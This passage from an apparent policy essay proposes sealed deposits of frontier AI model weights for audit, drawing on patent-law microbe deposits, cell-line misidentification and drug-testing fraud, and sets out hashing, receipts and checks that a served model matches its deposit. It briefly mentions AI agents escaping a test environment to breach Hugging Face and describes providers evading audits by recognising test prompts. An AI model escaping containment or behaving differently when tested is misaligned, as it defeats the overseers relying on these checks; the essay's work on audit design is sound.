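US law was less strict about timing. In *Lundak*, also decided in 1985, the Federal Circuit let an inventor keep control of a culture while the patent application was pending, provided that the public could get it once the patent issued. An auditor needs the copy of the weights to be outside the developer's control earlier, before anyone knows which evidence will be embarrassing.

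### A depository in another country

Whether a depository can be abroad was at issue in a US patent dispute over cheese-making. In 1965 Knud Aunstrup found a fungus in Copenhagen that produces an enzyme for curdling milk. His employer, Novo, deposited a sample with the Centraalbureau voor Schimmelcultures (CBS) in Baarn, in the Netherlands, which was then a private foundation with some Dutch government funding. Others could obtain the sample only with Novo's written consent, until Novo lifted this restriction in 1969. Louis Feldman, a rival applicant for a US patent on the same process, had used the US government collection in Peoria. He argued that a private collection beyond the reach of US law could not support a US patent.

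The judges in *Feldman v. Aunstrup* (Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, 1975) disagreed and focused on whether the culture would remain available. A CBS official had described the collection's preservation methods in detail, and an expert from the Peoria laboratory itself had called CBS very reliable. Feldman offered no evidence to the contrary. On this view, a depository's competence and record matter more than its nationality or ownership.

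That is a sensible approach to storage, but an audit also depends on access. Feldman had complained that the US Patent Office could not be sure of obtaining the Dutch culture while the application was pending. The judges answered that the office could demand a specimen from the applicant. An AI regulator that had to go through the developer to get a copy held abroad would gain very little from the deposit.

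### Closed weights that others already hold

Developers already let outsiders hold closed weights for commercial or national-security reasons. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, were to share it. Los Alamos planned to move Venado to a classified network, separate from the internet and OpenAI's servers.

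Cloud companies hold many more closed models. Amazon's Bedrock service lets customers use models from Anthropic and other developers. According to its documentation, each developer's models sit in separate accounts, and Amazon staff run these accounts and copy the developer's software into them. The developer cannot enter the accounts, so it cannot read customers' prompts. Google sells a version of Gemini that runs on machines in the customer's own building, without an internet connection if necessary.

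So developers are willing to hand over a working copy of a model and give up day-to-day control of it. But they do this under business agreements that specify which version they supply and limit what the holder may do with it. A Los Alamos physicist or a Bedrock customer may use the model but has no general right to examine its weights or invite an auditor to do so.

After an incident, a regulator could still order a cloud company to seal the weights file it had been using to serve customers. The developer would not have to send out the weights again, and there would be less doubt about which version had been in use.

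### Comparing the candidates

Five kinds of institution could plausibly hold frontier weights for audit. None is good at everything.

| Candidate | Independence | Security skill | Computing power | Legal exposure | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing body | Separate from developers, but often reliant on their goodwill | Uneven | Moderate, often rented | Ministers can direct or restrict it | Uncertain; most are only a few years old |
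| National laboratory | Separate from developers, but may want to use the models | Very high | Very large | Its government can order or block access | Decades |
| Cloud company | Poor; many invest in developers or compete with them | High | The largest | Court orders, sometimes even for data held abroad | Good while the business pays |
| Non-profit | Good, if no developer funds it | Usually low | Little | Lawsuits it may be unable to afford | Poor without an endowment |
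| Treaty body | Best between states | None yet | None yet | Could have immunity from national courts | Good once it exists |

Cloud companies look like the most practical choice, since they already store these models and have the chips to run them. However, Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and all three build their own models. Google could not hold a Gemini deposit without failing the *Methylomonas* test. Storing the weights in a friendly country might not keep them out of reach of US courts, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities require an American provider to hand over data it controls, wherever that data is stored.

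A non-profit could be the depository most independent from developers, but also the easiest to steal from. State hackers are among the most likely thieves of frontier weights, and few non-profits could keep them out. A non-profit would be better suited to running the public register of hashes, which contains no weights.

Testing bodies have the most relevant skills because their staff examine frontier models as their job. Their testing role is also a reason not to give them the only copy. If one body stored the weights, tested them and decided who else could test them, nobody would check its work, and it would be tempted to use the copy whenever a test was convenient.

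A national laboratory is probably the best place for a sealed deposit today. Its guards and staff already protect weapons secrets, and it has enough computing power on site to run an audit without sending the weights elsewhere. Its main weakness is that it also does other work, and could use the model to look for software flaws that its government might want to exploit. The law should forbid any use of the deposited copy outside an authorised audit, and outside inspectors should check the machine's logs. If the laboratory wants the model for research, it can obtain a separate copy under contract, as Los Alamos did.

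### The dispute over British testers

A national laboratory also belongs to one country, and another country's government may object to its having access to a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The institute, which the British government set up in 2023, had relied on developers voluntarily letting it test models before release. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An unnamed official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

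The stated aim was to secure US systems before partners saw the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. That concern is reasonable for a model that can find software flaws, but Britain also has systems to secure. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model.

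The White House then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). President Trump had earlier said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models (Коммерсантъ, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*, 2026).

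The dispute was about early testing, and nobody had proposed depositing the weights, but a deposit could face similar interference. If the only sealed copy of an American model were at Los Alamos, a British investigator would need Washington's permission to use it. If the copy were meant for Britain, Washington could try to stop the developer from sending it. A request was enough to change Anthropic's behaviour towards a close ally, and the policy lasted less than three weeks. China would have no reason to regard either country's laboratory as neutral, and the United States would think the same of a Chinese one.

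### Could countries recognise one another's deposits?

Roughly two-thirds of the Budapest Treaty's member states have no depository of their own. They need not set one up, and they pay WIPO no contribution, according to *The Budapest Treaty on the International Recognition of the Deposit of Microorganisms* (Glantschnig, 2010). Recognising deposits made elsewhere would be attractive for weights, because one copy could serve every regulator and a thief would have fewer places to attack.

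Two of the treaty's rules would work badly for AI. The depositor may choose any recognised depository, and member states may not add their own requirements to the treaty's. A developer could therefore pick the depository with the slowest access or the weakest oversight, and every other member would have to accept it. A poor choice of depository for microbes mostly harms the depositor, who may lose the patent, but stolen weights could harm people in any country, including those whose governments had asked for stronger security. The regulators should choose the depository, and each should be able to inspect it.

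Export controls are a more serious obstacle. Under the Budapest Treaty, members should restrict the movement of deposited microbes only when national security, health or the environment requires it. For frontier models, governments would probably invoke national security every time. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The next administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply, but a similar rule could return.

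A narrower kind of recognition might work, in which countries accept a foreign depository's signed receipt showing the date and the file's hash. Members of the Budapest Treaty already accept a foreign depository's statements about dates and samples in much the same way. The copy would stay in the developer's home country, so no weights would cross a border. Auditors from other participating countries would travel to it under access rules fixed in advance.

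The host government could still turn the auditors away. Other members would need a way to put pressure on it, such as the right to keep the model out of their markets until the audit took place. This right would give the EU strong leverage, but a small country whose businesses already depended on the model would have less. A few allies could try the arrangement among themselves. Rivals would find even a promise of access hard to believe. A jointly guarded site or a treaty body would be more credible to them, if they could ever agree to set one up.

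### Who should pay

Developers should pay for the depository, since their products create the need for audits, but they should not decide how much it receives. If each developer negotiated its own annual fee, it could threaten to pay less or to move its deposit whenever the depository opened a file or reported a problem. Such threats could influence even honest managers, because they would know which decisions put next year's budget at risk.

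Culture collections are less vulnerable because they have many customers. Glantschnig counted 3,114 new deposits in 2009 across the 39 authorities of the time, an average of about 80 each. There are few frontier AI developers, and if five of them funded a weight depository through equal fees, each would supply a fifth of its income.

The Budapest system also gives depositors little chance to bargain. Each depository sets its own fees and charges once for the whole storage period. Its government reports any change to WIPO, which must publish every depository's fees at least once a year. Hungary, for example, reported new fees for its national collection in early 2025, and WIPO announced that they would apply from 26 March. A developer that had already paid for 30 years could not threaten to stop paying. However, the depository would have to cover rising costs for decades from a single payment,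 so it would need a protected reserve.

A compulsory levy would be safer. The US Congress addressed a similar conflict of interest after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies and funded it through a levy, which falls mainly on those companies in proportion to their market value. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget, and companies must pay the levy even if they dislike the board's findings.

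An AI regulator could charge developers in proportion to their revenue or the computing power they use for training, put the money into one fund, and pay the depository from it under a multi-year budget. Governments could pay for the initial building and security work. They should not fund everything through yearly appropriations, because a minister could then put the same pressure on the depository as a large customer could. The fund would also have to pay for inspections, which the Budapest Treaty does not provide for.

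## What to deposit, and when

A culture collection can do little with an unlabelled sample, so the Budapest Treaty's regulations list what a depositor must send with each one. Rule 6.1(a), in BELSPO's *Rule 6. Making the Original Deposit*, requires a signed statement containing the items below, each of which has a fairly close equivalent for a model.

| With a culture | With a model |
|---|---|
| A declaration that the treaty governs the deposit, and a promise to leave the culture in place | The law or agreement that governs access, and a promise not to recall the copy |
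| The depositor's name and address | The company that controls the model, and an engineer to contact |
| Conditions for growing, storing and testing the culture | The hardware, software and settings needed to run the model, with sample inputs and expected outputs |
| For a mixed culture, its components and a way to check for them | Every model and filter in the product, with a hash of each |
| The depositor's own reference | The internal name of the exact version |
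| Known dangers to health or the environment, or a statement that the depositor knows of none | Dangerous abilities found, and the tests used to look for them |

According to WIPO, neither the depositor nor the collection can waive any of these items. The collection must keep the deposit for at least 30 years, and for five years after the latest request for a sample, even if the inventor abandons the patent application. Likewise, a developer should have no right to recall its deposited weights because it has dropped the product or is in a dispute with the regulator.

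The depositor's reference can be a plain laboratory code. A model's reference should not be its marketing name, because a developer can change the weights behind that name. *safety cases we can check together 2* proposed publishing a hash with every deployed version and warned that the "Model 4.5" people use on two successive days "might actually be different models."

The rule on dangers would be too weak for AI, since a depositor who has never looked for dangers can truthfully report knowing of none. A developer should have to list the tests it ran and the dangerous abilities it did not test for. The rule on mixed cultures suits AI better. The product customers call "the model" may be several models, including one that decides which of the others should answer. An auditor who received only one of them could not reproduce the product.

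Rule 6.3 also lets a collection specify the form and quantity of the culture, and Rule 6.4 gives it only a few grounds for refusal, such as a tube that arrives broken. A weights depository could similarly require file formats that cannot run hidden code when opened. Its grounds for refusal should be just as narrow, so that it cannot refuse a deposit for being politically awkward.

### The package

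The weights alone are not enough to reproduce what users experienced. A full package would contain the following.

| Item | Why an auditor needs it | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at the precision served | They determine how the deployed model responds | Depository |
| Final weights before compression, if different | They are easier to fine-tune | Depository |
| Tokenizer | It turns text into the numbered pieces the model reads; with the wrong one, a question becomes nonsense | Depository |
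| Architecture and inference code | Nobody can run the weights without them | Depository |
| System prompts, the developer's standing instructions | They change behaviour without changing the weights | Depository, with dates of use |
| Safety filters | They affect which requests and answers get through | Depository, with the weights of any filter that is itself a model |
| Tool setup | What an agent can do depends on what it can search, run or buy | Depository, for settings and permissions; outside services stay where they are |
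| Weights from the end of each training stage | They help to show when a behaviour appeared | Depository |
| Other checkpoints | They allow a rerun of part of the training | Developer, under a hash |
| Training data | It may explain where a behaviour came from | Developer; the depository gets a list with a hash of each file |
| Training logs | They record interruptions, changed settings and restarts | Developer, under a hash |
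| Evaluation logs | They show whether the developer published what it found | Depository |

An item can stay with the developer if an auditor can start work without it and would notice if it disappeared. Training data meets this test. It is also bulky and often contains copyrighted works and personal information that a depository would rather not hold. The list of hashes lets anyone who has a file check whether the developer trained on it, but only if the copies are identical, because changing even a comma changes the hash.

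Training logs are small enough to deposit, but they would help a thief build the next model as well as run this one. The case for depositing evaluation logs is stronger, because a developer accused of hiding a bad result has a strong reason to destroy them. Proof of retention would reveal that the logs were missing but would not recover them.

An ordinary hash can give away a short text, such as a system prompt, because an outsider can hash one guess after another until the result matches. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the standard solution, a cryptographic commitment:

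com = Commit(*m*; *ρ*)

Here *m* is the file, *ρ* is a random number that the developer keeps secret, and com is the fingerprint it publishes. The fingerprint binds the developer to one file without revealing anything about *m*. The depository should hold a copy of *ρ*, because otherwise the developer could claim to have lost it and avoid showing which file it had committed to.

A signed list can then link the items in the package. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a funding agency signs a list with separate hashes for the approved model, its instructions, the scoring rules and the software that runs it. The agency puts the list in a public log when it adopts the policy, so it cannot quietly change the list later. A developer could do the same for every item in its package, so that changing the system prompt would change only one line of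 the list.

### How large the files are

The finished weights of a trillion-weight model take 2 TB at 2 bytes each. A checkpoint from which training can resume is much larger. The training program usually keeps a more precise copy of every weight, plus two running averages that it uses to decide the next adjustment. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) notes that training cannot restart successfully without this extra material. *LLMTailor* (2026) puts the whole checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit weights:

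2 (weight) + 4 (precise copy) + 4 + 4 (averages) = 14 bytes per weight

That gives 14 TB for one checkpoint and 700 TB for 50. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports a similar size, 13.8 TB, for the checkpoint of a trillion-weight model.

Newer methods can save space. The system in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) leaves out the 16-bit weights and rebuilds them from the precise copy on loading, which saves 2 bytes per weight. Its checkpoint for a model with 167 billion weights took about 2 TB, or 12 bytes per weight. The training method in *Motif 3* (2026) needs only one running average for most weights. *M+Adam* (2026) lists setups that store the averages at 16 bits and need 6 to 8 bytes per weight in total. Fifty checkpoints could therefore take from 300 to 700 TB, so a depository should ask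 which method the developer used before buying storage.

The figure of 2 bytes per finished weight is now often too high. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 5.6 TB at 2 bytes each. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported that the published files total 1.56 TB, or about 0.56 bytes per weight. The files are smaller because the weights are stored as 4-bit numbers, or half a byte each, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. The format also stores scaling factors, which account for part of the other 0.06 bytes or so.

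Moonshot AI allowed for 4-bit rounding during training, from the fine-tuning stage onward, rather than only rounding the weights of a finished model. An auditor who ran a 16-bit copy from training might be testing a slightly different model from the one customers used, so the package has to include the weights at the precision served, even when a more precise version exists.

Few audits need all 50 resumable checkpoints. An auditor who wants to know whether a hidden behaviour came from the original training or from later fine-tuning can compare the finished weights from the end of each stage. For four stages, these weights take up 8 TB, and a 4-bit version for serving adds about 0.6 TB, so the whole set would fit on one large hard drive. Preparing it should be little trouble, since some developers already save weights for serving separately from resumable checkpoints. *FlashNext-RL* (2026)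 describes a training run that saved 923 GB for resuming and about 225 GB for serving and evaluation.

Resumable checkpoints are mainly useful for rerunning part of training to check the developer's account of it. If the developer chose which checkpoints to deposit, it could leave out any that would reveal a problem. It should instead register a hash of every checkpoint, keep the files, and let the auditor choose which to examine.

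Early-stage weights carry an extra risk, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse dangerous requests may be more useful to a thief than the finished model.

### Late deposits in patent law

Robert Lundak, a professor at the University of California, applied for a US patent on a human cell line on 26 March 1981. He apparently believed that the American Type Culture Collection already had samples, but they were not deposited there until 2 April. The examiner rejected the application because the deposit came seven days after the filing, and the Patent Office refused to move the filing date.

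The Federal Circuit reversed the rejection in 1985. Lundak and colleagues had kept the cells in their laboratories throughout, so the Patent Office could have asked for a sample at any time. Adding the deposit's number and date later did not change the written description of the invention. The Patent Office had warned that late deposits would invite sham applications. The judges replied that the old deadline was easy for dishonest applicants to evade and unnecessary for honest ones, because the examiner relied on the inventor's paperwork either way.

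Leith (1986), in *Biological Deposits Necessary for Patent Protection*, thought the court had dismissed this danger too quickly. The old deadline was easy to apply, but an examiner now had to judge in each case whether the late sample was the original one. An inventor might use the delay to deposit "improved or switched samples". The current US rule, described in the USPTO's *2406 Time of Making an Original Deposit* (2015), partly meets this objection by requiring a late depositor to promptly supply a statement, from someone in a position to know, that the material is what the application identified.

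Leith's worry is more serious for AI. A week is long enough to fine-tune away an embarrassing behaviour and deposit the altered model, and a statement from one of the developer's own employees would not be very reassuring. Unlike Lundak, however, a developer can register a hash of the weights on the day training ends, so that anyone with access can check a later copy against it. This check would expose a substituted model, though the developer could still fail to deliver a copy at all.

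A developer can meet the deadline and still deposit the wrong file, so a deadline is useful only if someone later compares the deposit with the model in use.

The European Patent Office (EPO) has been much stricter. Its decision *G 2/93* (1995) concerned a US government application involving a hepatitis A virus. The government said it had deposited the virus on time, but it did not give the EPO the collection's number for the deposit until almost seven years after the priority date, the date from which the application claimed to be first. The rules allowed 16 months. The government argued that the number was only a convenience, since a scientist could have found the virus from its description.

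The EPO's Enlarged Board of Appeal disagreed. Supplying the number counted as the applicant's irrevocable consent to public access, so without it the invention was not properly disclosed. An applicant who did not yet have the number at filing had to identify the culture clearly enough to match it to the number later, normally by giving the applicant's own reference and the collection's name. The case also involved several virus strains deposited under the same in-house name, but the Enlarged Board left that problem to another board.

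An audit deposit still needs a link between the file and a specific model version, though not for the EPO's reason, since the public will not get the model. Without that link, a developer with a dozen versions under one name could make it very hard to establish which version a deposited file belongs to. The developer should therefore put the deposit number and the hash in the model's registry entry before release, and should not be able to add them after an incident.

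### Choosing the moment

A regulator could require the deposit at the end of training, at first internal use or at public release. Public release is too late, although it is the easiest point to define and would create the fewest copies. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a testing environment, and a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it.

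Depositing weights at the end of training would be early enough, but that point is hard to identify because developers keep training models in further stages. Many of the resulting models are failed experiments that nobody will use, and a depository that stored them all would be guarding many files for little benefit.

The best deadline for depositing the copy itself is the model's first internal use. "Use" should mean any work other than training and simple question-and-answer tests. Tests in which the model acts as an agent with tools should count, or the rule would miss a case like the Hugging Face breach. Developers will object that their unreleased models are their most valuable secrets. That is a good reason to limit the rule to models capable of serious harm and to keep the copies sealed, but not to wait until release.

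The obligations can be spread over three dates:

- **End of each training stage:** the developer registers a hash of the weights that day.
- **Before first internal use:** the depository receives the weights, tokenizer and code, and confirms that the hash matches.
- **Before public release:** the developer adds the served version, prompts, filters and tool setup, and waits for the depository to confirm that the package runs.

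The developer should not leave any of this to the last day. WIPO warns inventors that a patent office will recognise only the physical receipt of a living sample, not the intention to deposit one. Parcels get delayed or broken, and importing some cell lines and viruses into the United States can take months. Testing whether a sample is alive takes two to five days for most bacteria and up to a month for some animal viruses. If the first sample was dead when it arrived, the replacement gets a new deposit date.

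The equivalent problems for a model are a damaged drive, a missing decryption key, or code that runs only on chips the depository does not have. Getting an export licence could take longer than fixing all of these. Over a steady connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying the basic package would take about two hours, but copying 700 TB of checkpoints would take six and a half days. A developer that sends everything two weeks before release would probably have time to fix an ordinary mistake.

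WIPO also blames poor communication. Scientists may know little about the legal requirements, while their patent agents may not know that a microbe needs special handling. In at least one case, a collection learned late that a microbe needed conditions the collection could not immediately provide. A developer's lawyers and engineers could easily miscommunicate in the same way, so one named person should be responsible for the whole package.

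### Changes that need a new deposit

Under Rule 8 of the Budapest regulations, a depositor can amend the scientific description of a deposited culture without changing the culture itself. The depositor sends a signed note with the deposit's number and the old and new wording, and can ask for a dated confirmation. A similar distinction would keep AI deposits manageable. New weights would need a new deposit, while other changes would need only a dated amendment.

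| Change | What the developer should send |
|---|---|
| A further round of training, however short | The new weights, as a new deposit |
| Compression for cheaper serving | The compressed weights, as a new deposit linked to the original |
| A new system prompt | The text and the date it took effect, as an amendment |
| A retrained safety filter | The filter's new weights; the main model's deposit stands |
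| Access to a new tool, such as a web browser | The new settings and permissions, as an amendment, with any new safety tests |
| New inference code or a different chip | The code and settings, as an amendment, with repeated sample outputs |

The size of a change to the weights is a poor basis for exempting it from deposit, since a short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Test scores are not much better, because an auditor may be looking for behaviour that the tests miss.

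Compression is a less clear-cut case because the developer does not mean to change what the model does. Rounding the weights can still affect rare answers, and the compressed file has a different hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how a trusted execution environment can certify that one file is a compressed version of another. An auditor could use that certificate to connect the two deposits without relying on the developer's word. The certificate would not show that the two versions behave identically, so the depository still needs both.

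A developer that updates its weights every day would soon overwhelm this system. The developer could instead register a hash of each daily version, keep the files itself for a fixed period, and deposit a full copy once a month and whenever a serious incident occurs. The depository could also compare hashes to avoid storing unchanged files twice. The system in *FlashNext-RL* already links each new set of weights to unchanged files instead of writing them again.

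System prompts also change often, but they are only text, so a developer could send each new version automatically within minutes. If the developer also recorded when each version was live, an investigator would know which instructions the model had at the time of an incident.

### The receipt

Once a collection accepts a culture, it must issue a signed receipt under Rule 7. The receipt lists the names and addresses of the collection and the depositor, the date of deposit, the depositor's reference and the collection's own number. If the depositor supplied a scientific description, the receipt records that too. The date of deposit is the day the culture arrived, even if the paperwork was completed later.

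The receipt proves that the collection received and accepted something on that date, but not that the culture matches its description, because the collection records only that it received a description. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), a US viability test has to show only that the material can reproduce, and the depositor need not prove that it does what the patent application describes.

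The receipt for a model should include the signed list of hashes, which identifies the exact contents of every file in the package. If a dispute arises ten years later, anyone with access can use the list to check whether the stored files are the ones the depository received.

The hashes cannot show that the developer sent the model it was using, or that its training records are true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly argues that recording the source of training data on a blockchain does not prove the record is true, and that a hash of the weights is even weaker evidence that a model is trustworthy. The receipt should therefore state which checks the depository has made and which items rest only on the developer's word.

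If a regulator orders a cloud company to seal a copy it already holds, the copy should carry the date of sealing, because the company or the developer could have changed it before then. The Budapest regulations have a similar rule for ordinary deposits made before a collection joined the system. When one of these becomes a treaty deposit, Rule 6.4(d) dates it from the day the collection gained its official status, even if the culture arrived years earlier.

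Budapest Rule 9.2 forbids a collection to tell outsiders whether it holds a particular culture, which protects inventors whose patent applications are still secret. A developer may need the same protection before releasing a model, when only the regulator should see the deposit receipt. After release, the rule should be reversed, and the public should be able to look up the deposit's date, number and hash. A journalist or customer could then check whether a product's weights had been deposited, without learning anything that would help someone steal them.

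## Checking that the deposit is the model in use

A receipt shows that a depository holds a file, but not that it is the right file. Checking the deposit takes two tests. A viability test shows that the deposit works, meaning that a culture grows or a model loads and produces output. An identity test shows that the deposit is what the depositor says it is. The second test is needed because a healthy culture of the wrong microbe, or a working copy of last year's model, would pass the first.

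### What Budapest depositories test

Rule 10 of the Budapest regulations requires only viability tests. According to WIPO, a collection must test a microbe promptly after it arrives, at reasonable intervals, and whenever the depositor asks. The collection then states in writing whether the microbe is viable.

The rule does not require the collection to check that it has the right microbe. The regulations "strongly" recommend, but do not require, that the depositor supply a scientific description. A collection that grows its own stock for distribution will often ask the depositor to check that stock, but the depositor may decline. If a culture dies in storage, the depositor can send another with a signed statement alleging that it is the same microbe. National law determines who has the burden of proof if someone disputes this.

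The patent system can rely on a depositor's word about what was deposited because a wrong deposit mainly hurts the depositor. An AI developer with something to hide could benefit from depositing the wrong model, so its word is much weaker evidence that the deposit is the model in use.

### What mistaken identity has cost biology

Even honest scientists often work with the wrong material. Cell lines are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. The first human cell line, HeLa, came from a cancer patient, Henrietta Lacks, in 1951, and it grows so vigorously that a few stray cells can take over another culture. In 1968 the geneticist Stanley Gartler reported that 19 supposedly separate lines were all HeLa (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, 2022, *Cell line authentication*).

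Many researchers went on using them. Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, found 32,755 articles based on misidentified cells. About half a million other papers had cited those articles. Souren and colleagues mention an estimate that research on two of the false lines, which scientists mistook for throat cancer and normal intestine, cost roughly $990 million.

The German collection DSMZ, formerly the DSM, checked 848 leukaemia and lymphoma cell lines that it received between 1990 and 2014 for contamination with other lines. Among lines that came from their creators or from certified cell banks, the contaminated share fell from 15% to 6%. Among lines passed on by other laboratories, it stayed between 14% and 18%. A depository that trusted the labels would therefore have stored the wrong cells fairly often, even when nobody meant to deceive it.

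Biologists can now check a cell line's identity cheaply by counting how often certain short pieces of DNA repeat at fixed places in the genome and comparing the counts with a reference profile. Under the current standard, two samples match if they share at least 80% of their variants across 13 such places, and a result of 60% to 79% requires further investigation. Weiskirchen (2026), in *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*, estimates that the test costs under €40 and takes half a day.

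The test has helped, but only where someone requires it. The *International Journal of Cancer* began requiring proof of identity in 2010. Between July 2018 and June 2021, its editors still found that 216 of 4,138 human cell lines in submitted papers (5.2%) were misidentified, and six papers came with clearly falsified documents. *Cell line authentication: a commercial service provider perspective* reports misidentification rates of 4.7% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025 at one British testing company. The company's customers chose to have their cells tested, so the rate elsewhere may well be higher.

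A matching profile does not guarantee matching behaviour. Weiskirchen gives the example of a heavily edited stem cell line, which can keep its parent's profile and still behave differently. A fine-tuned model poses the same problem, since it may answer nearly every question as its parent did.

### When the depositor is a suspect

In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The federal government had not systematically recorded which laboratories held the bacterium, according to the National Academies. The FBI therefore had laboratories send in samples of their own cultures of the Ames strain used in the letters, and built a repository from them. Scientists searched the repository for four mutations found in the attack spores, as Federal News Network's *One year after FBI closes Ivins case, doubts still linger* describes. The search led to RMR-1029,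 a flask kept by the Army researcher Bruce Ivins.

Ivins had submitted a sample in April 2002 that bore the flask's label but lacked the mutations. Prosecutors said he was trying to hide his guilt. The blog emptywheel reported that journalists from McClatchy, ProPublica and Frontline later reviewed thousands of pages of FBI files and found that the bureau had not been entirely open about the samples Ivins submitted.

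The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) examined the FBI's follow-up experiments and found weaker evidence than the Justice Department had stated that the sample did not come from the flask. Only a minority of the spores in the flask carried the mutations, so a sample taken honestly from it could have missed them. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the panel called the science in the case as a whole consistent with the FBI's conclusion "but not as definitive as stated". Ivins died in 2008, before any trial.

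The FBI's main problem was that a possible suspect had chosen and prepared the evidence. A hash would have shown whether two files were the same, but it would not have solved that problem.

A company that wants to sell a generic drug in the US has to show that the body absorbs it much like the original. In 1989 it emerged that manufacturers including Vitarine and Bolar had cheated by having laboratories test the brand-name drug in place of their own, so the laboratories' measurements could be accurate but were of the wrong pills. US drug regulators dealt with this problem by changing who picks the sample.

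The Food and Drug Administration responded with a rule on reserve samples, finalized in 1993. The manufacturer, or sponsor, ships more of the drug than the study needs, and the testing laboratory randomly picks which packages to use and which to reserve. The laboratory itself keeps the reserve for at least five years after the drug's approval. The reserve must be large enough for the agency to run all the standard quality tests five times.

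A regulator could have an auditor pick one of the machines serving customers, at a time the developer could not predict, and compute the hash of the weights loaded on it. If that hash matched the hash of the deposited weights, the auditor would have much better evidence that the deposit was the model in use than any file the developer chose to send could provide.

### Checking a model, step by step

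Visits are expensive, and a developer abroad may refuse them. A depository can do most of its checking from its own building, in the following order.

| Check | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash on arrival | The file is the one the developer registered | The developer registered the wrong file |
| Load and run | The package is complete and works | It is a working copy of another model |
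| Comparison with the live service on secret prompts | The two behave alike on those prompts | They differ rarely, or too slightly to notice |
| Repeat comparisons at random times | The match has lasted | Some customers get a different model |

The hash is the quickest check. At one gigabyte per second, computing it for a 2 TB file takes a little over half an hour. The depository then loads the model, runs the sample inputs from the package and compares the results with the expected outputs. This test is the counterpart of Rule 10. The depository should repeat it at intervals, because a file can remain intact after the software and chips needed to run it are no longer available. A match doesn't prove that the deposit is the model in use, since the developer supplied the expected outputs too.

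The auditor should compare the deposit with the live service by using ordinary customer accounts and prompts that look like everyday requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists benchmark evasion as one way a provider could cheat, in which the provider recognises test questions and sends only those to the right model. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, cite Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that behaved differently during emissions tests.

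The auditor can compare either the text of the answers or the probabilities the model assigned in producing them. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next, and the service picks one. Two models may pick the same token but assign it different probabilities, so the probabilities reveal more per request. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) averaged these probabilities over repeated requests for a single token and could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

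Many services do not reveal these probabilities. A regulator could order the developer to give them to auditors, but a special interface would show the developer which requests came from an auditor. Requiring the developer to offer the probabilities to all customers, or relying only on the model's text output, would be safer.

Chauvin and colleagues compare a service's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour, which requires no copy of the weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem and lists possible causes of a change, including fine-tuning, compression and a new system prompt. A depository could run such a test daily and check each alarm against the register. If the developer had filed neither a new deposit nor an amendment, the depository would run the full comparison.

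### Why honest copies give different answers

Comparing the deposited model's answers with those of the model in use is difficult because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model answered one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose its most likely token.

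The same model can answer the same prompt differently because of rounding, which also makes training hard to repeat. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can slightly change the sum. That order can depend on the chips, the software and how many customers' requests the server is processing together, which varies with how busy it is. Some models also send each token to only a few specialised parts of the network, and the choice can depend on what other customers are asking at that moment. When two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

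Karvonen and colleagues removed most of this variation by having the service and the checker share a seed, the starting number for the random choices. More than 98% of tokens then matched. Their test could tell a model compressed to 4 bits from the 16-bit original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes to how the service ran the model took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one of the three models, the test missed the smallest changes when it had to allow for several types of chip, but detected them when the checker used the same hardware and software as the service. This is a strong practical reason for the deposit package to specify the chips and software the service uses.

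A mismatch can come from a bug rather than cheating. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. An auditor comparing that service with a deposited copy would probably have raised an alarm, and the right response would have been to ask Anthropic for an explanation.

### How well the tests catch a substitute

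Some resellers of AI models already substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 models sold through unofficial services and found that 11 did not match their labels. Some sold as GPT-5 behaved more like cheaper Chinese models. These swaps were crude, but a developer hiding a change from a regulator would probably use a closer substitute and might send it only part of the traffic.

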